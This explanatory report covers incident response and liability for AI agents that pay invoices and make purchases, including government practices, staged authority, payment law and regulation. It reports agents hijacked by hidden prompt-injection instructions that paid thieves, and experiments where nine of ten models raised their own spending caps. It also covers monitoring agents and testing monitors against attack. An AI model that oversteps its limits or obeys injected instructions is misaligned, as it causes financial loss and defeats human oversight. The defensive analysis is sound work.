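On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents involving AI agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They are meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy agents.

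Much of the advice would help the company with the invoice agent. As the National Law Review summarises it, operators should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses in their controls. Operators should keep agents away from monitoring systems and logs. They should also test the monitors with attacks, because the text a monitor reads may contain an attack on the monitor. After an incident, they should pause similar agents and check key facts with both people and models from another family. Before restarting, they should verify that the improved controls would have caught the incident.

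The practices define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures for defining the task's scope or ensuring human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The agencies give unauthorised financial transactions as one example. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which the system is the target, a control incident involves harm caused by the agent itself.

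In the wallet experiments, nine of the ten models raised their own spending cap to pay three invoices. That would fit this definition if the change counted as significant. The theft of $1,900 would not fit it, because the payer followed an attacker's hidden instruction.

TechRadar's contributor calls this exclusion a blind spot. BeyondTrust makes a more practical objection in the article that Lebanon24 summarises: the agent's intent is often unknown during an incident. At 9:20 on Tuesday, the company knows that its agent paid an unapproved account, but it may take days to establish whether a hidden sentence, a software error or the model's own reasoning caused the payment. Both critics work for firms that sell security products, but the invented incident supports BeyondTrust's objection.

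There is a reasonable case for excluding prompt injection. It involves an attacker, so existing guidance on cyberattacks applies at least in part, whereas incidents in which an agent breaks its limits unprompted had no established category. Separating the two also helps researchers count them. The distinction does little harm if the company uses it only to classify incidents afterwards, but it would do harm if the response plan could not start until someone had ruled out an injection. The plan should start whenever the agent does something it had no authority to do, whatever the cause.

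TechRadar's contributor also criticises the practices for naming four layers to monitor (the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network) but not identity. A company that rents an agent from a vendor may have no access to any of these layers, but it has its own records of which credentials the agent used. In the same article, the contributor counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which affected an outside party. Such cases are rare in testing. One laboratory disclosed six in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. That rate doesn't apply to deployed agents, which work on different tasks and face real attackers.

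### NIST's plan to revise its incident guide

NIST's general guide to incident response is SP 800-61, last updated in April 2025. Internal Report (IR) 8621 summarises a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants and sets out how NIST plans to adapt the guide to AI. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

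If NIST goes ahead with both parts, they could cover the invoice agent better than the October practices do. Part A would cover a payment caused by a hidden instruction, and Part B would cover payments of disputed invoices that the agent made because it misunderstood its task. The company would still need a single plan for the first hour, when it doesn't yet know which part applies.

ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants thought monitoring of networks, devices and identities could miss prompt injections and changes in a model's behaviour, so they also wanted records of the agent's reasoning. These would complement the proposed identity logs, which show what the agent did, by showing the text in its context that caused it. NIST plans to examine whether SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs, needs to cover such records. Participants recognised that keeping them can conflict with protecting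 sensitive information, as happens when suppliers email card numbers.

IR 8621 sets no deadlines for this work. For now, the company can use the existing version of SP 800-61 for the overall process and add steps specific to its agent, such as saving the context and searching for other agents that read the same invoice.

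## Deciding who is accountable and who bears the loss

In the hypothetical $1,900 theft, one developer made both changes that let the thief in, and no one else had to approve them. The company can prevent this by deciding before launch who may change the agent and who is accountable for its results. It should also find out beforehand who will bear any loss the bank can't recover.

### Roles and sign-off

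| Responsibility | Who has it | What they should not also do |
|---|---|---|
| Owns the agent and answers for its results | Head of finance operations | Raise its limits |
| Sets its limits | Risk committee | Run the agent from day to day |
| Puts approved changes into the software | Systems administrator | Propose or approve those changes |
| Approves individual payments | Accounts manager | Edit supplier records |
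| Watches the logs and alarms | Security analyst | Report to the agent's owner |
| Stops the agent | Any of these people, or whoever is on duty | Restart it alone |

The head of finance operations benefits when the agent clears invoices faster, so someone else should decide whether the agent can safely have a higher spending limit. One person can stop the agent, but restarting it requires two, because an unnecessary stop does little harm, while a hasty restart can send money to a thief.

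A company with only three finance staff can't assign a different person to every row. It can still make sure nobody both proposes and approves a change, and ask its bank to require two people to authorize any increase in the account's limit. Each approval should record the new limit, the exact version of the agent, who approved it and when the permission expires.

A company that buys its agent from a vendor still needs these roles. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026) leaves responsibility with the firms the FCA supervises and their senior managers, whether they build a system or buy it, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* adds that senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks. Paying its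 own suppliers doesn't bring a company under FCA supervision, but the same standard would suit its head of finance operations.

### What the risk committee should see

Suppose the agent's owner asks for a higher limit because the agent has paid small invoices for three months without a mistake. That is 1,620 payments, which puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 0.19%, or one bad payment a month. The record shows even less about attacks, because perhaps nobody tried one. The committee should therefore ask for more:

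- the latest adaptive attack test, with the version tested, the number of attempts and how much the testers knew
- the test in which a person plays a fully hijacked agent, showing which rule refused each damaging request
- the number of genuine invoices the agent paid correctly, paid wrongly or sent to staff
- near misses, such as a bad payment that someone happened to notice during the overnight hold
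- the time it took, in a drill, to stop the agent and revoke its credentials
- the maximum loss under the new limit, and how many past invoices the old one held up

Near misses are easy to leave out of incident reports because no money was lost. The FCA expects financial firms to include significant AI failures and near misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

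The committee can then compare the benefit with the added risk. Raising the daily cap from $45,000 to $50,000 would save two hours of staff time a month, worth $960 a year at $40 an hour. It would also add $10,000 to the most a hijacker could take in two days. If the company recovered none of that money, the higher cap would be worthwhile only if the company expected fewer than 0.096 hijacks of this kind a year, or about one a decade. If it expected to recover 90%, because most of the money could go only to established suppliers, the break-even point would be about one a year. The case for this increase therefore depends more on how much the company could recover than on the agent's clean record.

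### From drafting payments to wider authority

The company can give the agent authority in four stages:

| Stage | What the agent may do without approval | Maximum loss in two days | Conditions for entering the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft | Match invoices and draft payments, which a person sends | None | Named owner, working logs and a tested stop |
| 2. Known suppliers | Pay invoices under $5,000 to accounts already on file, up to $20,000 a day | $40,000 | Two months of accurate drafts; the policy engine refuses every damaging test request |
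| 3. Routine invoices | Also pay new suppliers, up to $2,000 a day in total, under a $45,000 daily cap | $90,000 | Three months at stage 2 with every near miss explained; staff phone each new supplier |
| 4. Wider authority | Also pay invoices of $5,000 to $10,000 to suppliers it has paid for a year, up to a further $20,000 a day | $130,000 | Six months at stage 3, a new adaptive test and a rehearsed payment recall |

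The periods are judgement calls, and a company with fewer invoices would need longer ones. Stage 2 already saves a lot of work, because the agent can pay 16 small invoices a day at $1,200 each, or up to 320 of the month's 540.

An agent should move back to an earlier stage automatically. A payment to an account that no employee approved stops the agent and returns it to stage 1. A new model, tool or set of instructions moves it back one stage until it passes its tests again, and so does a permission that expires without renewal. The FCA similarly says that agents need "continuous, conditional assurance", and its examples of poor practice include failing to adapt monitoring as a system changes.

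Many financial firms are still near the first stage. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes an October survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out.

### Was the payment authorised?

Under payment law, who bears the loss when money goes missing depends first on whether the account holder authorised the payment. The bank often has to refund an unauthorised payment, but if the payment was authorised, the account holder usually bears the loss and has to pursue whoever caused it.

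In the US, Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Under the definition quoted in Bits about Money's *One Regulation E, Two Very Different Regimes*, a transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer starts it "without actual authority" and the consumer receives no benefit from it. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) explains that the consumer bears at most $50 of the loss if she reports the transfer within two days of discovering it and at most $500 if she reports it within 60 days, with no cap after that. The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorised.

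These caps may not protect a consumer who gave someone her card or login. If that person exceeds her instructions, she can be liable until she tells the bank that the permission has ended.

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the provider. A record that someone used the right credentials doesn't necessarily prove consent. The provider must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss (£35 in the UK) if their credentials were stolen, and all of it if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

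The table shows who is likely to bear the loss at first in three cases:

| Case | US consumer's bank account | UK or EU consumer's account | US business account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses stolen credentials | Bank, above the consumer's capped share | Bank, above the payer's small share | Business, if the bank followed the agreed security procedure |
| A hijacked agent pays within its permissions | Disputed | Unclear | Business, on the same condition |
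| The agent makes an honest mistake | Consumer | Usually the consumer | Business |

#### Stolen credentials

Stolen credentials are the clearest case for consumers. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treats transfers as unauthorised if they were made with logins stolen in a data breach or obtained by tricking the consumer. The same reasoning should apply when a thief steals an agent's key, although a British or European bank might argue that a customer who gave her password to an untested agent was grossly negligent.

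#### A hijacked agent

Suppose a consumer lets a shopping agent spend up to $100 from her bank account, and a hidden instruction on a web page makes it send $90 to a thief. The bank can argue that she gave the agent access and that it merely exceeded her instructions. She can reply that the thief started the payment without any authority.

Regulation E gives her argument some support, because its exception for shared access doesn't apply when someone obtains that access by fraud. But this thief influenced software that already had her login rather than obtaining it himself, so her case is weaker than that of someone whose password was stolen. Regulation E also refers to a "person" starting the transfer, and it isn't clear whether that person is the thief or the consumer acting through her software.

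Lawyers disagree about who bears the loss. In *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law firm Goodwin calls liability between banks and their customers "largely settled". In its view, customers who hand over credentials to a person or an AI are responsible until they revoke the permission, unless the bank breached its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association considers liability for a compromised agent an open question. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that agents could dramatically increase banks' liability. Consumers would be unwise to rely on the $50 cap on their liability if their agent is compromised.

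In the UK, Freshfields suggests that regulators might borrow from the rules on scams that trick people into sending payments. Under those rules, the sender's payment provider must reimburse most consumers, up to £85,000, and the recipient's provider pays half the cost. But this is only an analogy, and Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* notes that the UK has no specific guidance on liability for payments by agents.

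#### An honest mistake

The consumer is in the weakest position when nobody has attacked the agent. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight that matches every preference the user entered but leaves her only an hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. The agent had authority to make the payment, so her complaint is against the company that provides the agent. That dispute would depend on what she asked for, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

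A credit card gives her another option. The US rule for credit cards, Regulation Z, lets consumers dispute charges for goods or services that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. If she wins, Goodwin expects the merchant to bear the loss in practice. Merchants worry that customers will file these disputes simply because they dislike an agent's choice.

Suing the agent's provider may not be worth the trouble for a small purchase. Participants at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium thought product liability or negligence claims might be possible, but doubted that many consumers would bring them. Legal costs are high, and many online services require arbitration and bar group claims. The participants also debated whether the law of agency, which requires human agents to act loyally and within their authority, applies to software.

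### Why the invoice company has less protection

Regulation E protects consumers, so it doesn't cover the invoice company. In the US, commercial payment orders come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of state laws. The bank and the business can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. Goodwin explains that if the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the business even if nobody authorised it. In the EU and UK, larger businesses can also agree to give up some of the refund rights consumers have.

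If a hijacked agent pays a thief $9,200 using its own valid credentials, the company will probably bear the loss. If the thief posed as a real supplier, the company may still owe that supplier $9,200.

Before launch, the company can strengthen any later claim against the bank by making its controls part of their agreed procedure. If the agreement requires the bank to refuse transfers above $100,000 a day, or any large payment without the accounts manager's signature, the company has a much stronger claim when the bank lets one through. A rule that exists only in the company's own software doesn't strengthen its claim in this way.

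The company should also read the liability clause in its contract with the agent's vendor. Suppose it pays $1,000 a month for the agent and the vendor's liability is capped at a year's fees. After a $90,000 loss, the vendor would owe at most $12,000 even if its software was entirely at fault, and the company would have to recover the other $78,000 elsewhere.

### Card protections and insurance

The major card networks go further than US law and promise that cardholders won't pay for unauthorised transactions. This helps with stolen cards, but an agent's mistaken purchase may still count as authorised.

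American Express offers more. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* describes the cover American Express launched in April 2026 as the first purchase protection for agents from a card scheme, and in November Kiplinger still named American Express as the only card provider covering incorrect purchases by AI. The cover appears to be narrow, since Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?* says it applies to agents registered with American Express. A homemade agent with a card number in its settings would presumably not qualify.

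Visa has focused on the companies that run shopping agents, which must register, verify the user's instructions, enforce the limits the user set and keep records. Chargeflow (2026), a company that helps merchants with disputes, reports that Visa's October rules added duties for these platforms but no separate dispute rules for agents. A platform that follows the rules may avoid network fines, but Goodwin points out that customers can still sue it for exceeding its authority.

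None of this covers an invoice paid by bank transfer, so the company may want insurance. It should ask its insurer in writing whether its crime or cyber policy covers a transfer that its own agent made with valid credentials. An insurer might classify that as theft, deception or a voluntary payment, and the policy may treat each differently. A mistake that involves no thief may fit none of these categories. The company should also check the policy's limits and deductible. If the policy pays at most $50,000 for deception, after the company bears the first $25,000, a $90,000 loss would cost the company $40,000.

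### What regulators have said

British authorities have been the most active. In March 2026 the FCA said it would consider whether payments regulation needed to change for agents, a step beyond its usual policy of applying existing rules to new technology (Payment Expert, 2026). In July the Treasury opened a consultation on payment services that, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Payments View* (2026), singles out authentication standards and liability for payments by agents.

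In its November guidance, the FCA leaves open who pays. It asks firms to work out how they will recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to and where the customer can go for help. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments from agents at all, and what liabilities doing so would create. The FCA warns technology companies that calling themselves technology providers doesn't exempt them if their agents provide regulated services. Consumers should find out what protections they have, if any, according to CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog*.

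In the EU, the proposed Digital Fairness Act would cover consumer contracts made by AI agents. Chargeflow says the November proposal would require control settings for consumers and disclosure of conflicts of interest, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The act still has to pass the European Parliament and Council, and it wouldn't protect a business paying invoices. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial supervisor, proposed guidelines in November 2025 that would make boards and senior managers at financial institutions oversee AI risks, including those from agents. In the US, the Consumer Bankers Association thought in January that new federal rules were unlikely in the short term and might be unnecessary, and suggested private network rules instead.

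### Are the existing rules enough?

On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published principles for purchases by AI agents. In a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), the banks call the allocation of liability "unclear and inefficient" and complain that disputes don't involve everyone in the chain.

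InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026) describes five principles proposed by six banks: transparency, safety, privacy and data, choice, and interoperability. Customers and merchants would know when an agent is involved, whom it acts for and how it chooses, including whether a seller paid for a recommendation. This matters because an agent's provider might earn more by steering customers towards a particular product or payment method. Records would document the customer's instructions and intent, and liability would depend on where risks and errors arise. The principles are voluntary and have no timetable, though the banks plan a second paper on how to apply them.

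Others see less need for new law. GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind a global system of identity codes for organisations, argues that existing law can allocate liability but that practical proof that an agent had authority to act is missing. The payment company GoCardless took a similar position in July in its *AI Adoption Plan* (2026), which supported a UK review that preferred to build standards for agents within an existing framework instead of creating a new regime.

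By November, after testing agent payments with the FCA, GoCardless was less confident. Its *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) reported that today's rules make it hard to establish who is accountable, and called for a shared "trust framework" covering banks, businesses, regulators and AI companies. All these organisations have an interest in the outcome. Banks would like to share losses they might otherwise bear, GLEIF promotes identity codes, and GoCardless sells an alternative to cards.

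Better proof would settle some disputes. A signed mandate can show that a user allowed an agent to spend $80, but in the camera attack the merchant's false claims had raised that limit from $50. The signature doesn't determine whether the user, the merchant or the agent's provider should bear the extra $30. GLEIF may be right that courts can decide this from existing principles, but a consumer is unlikely to go to court over $30.

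Opinion on who is accountable is also divided. In a YouGov survey of 2,184 UK adults for GoCardless (2026), 44% thought the agent's provider should put a payment mistake right, while 22% would hold the payer accountable because they gave permission. Digital Transactions (2026) reports a survey of fraud and risk leaders in which 39% blamed the AI provider, 20% the customer, 14% the merchant and 11% the bank.

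The banks' proposal to place liability where errors enter is hard to apply when several errors contribute to a single theft. If criminals break into a supplier's mailbox and send the invoice company a hidden instruction, the supplier failed to protect its email, the model followed the instruction, and the company gave the agent a tool it didn't need. The company can settle part of the question in advance by agreeing with its vendor and its largest suppliers how they will share such a loss and which records they will use to decide.
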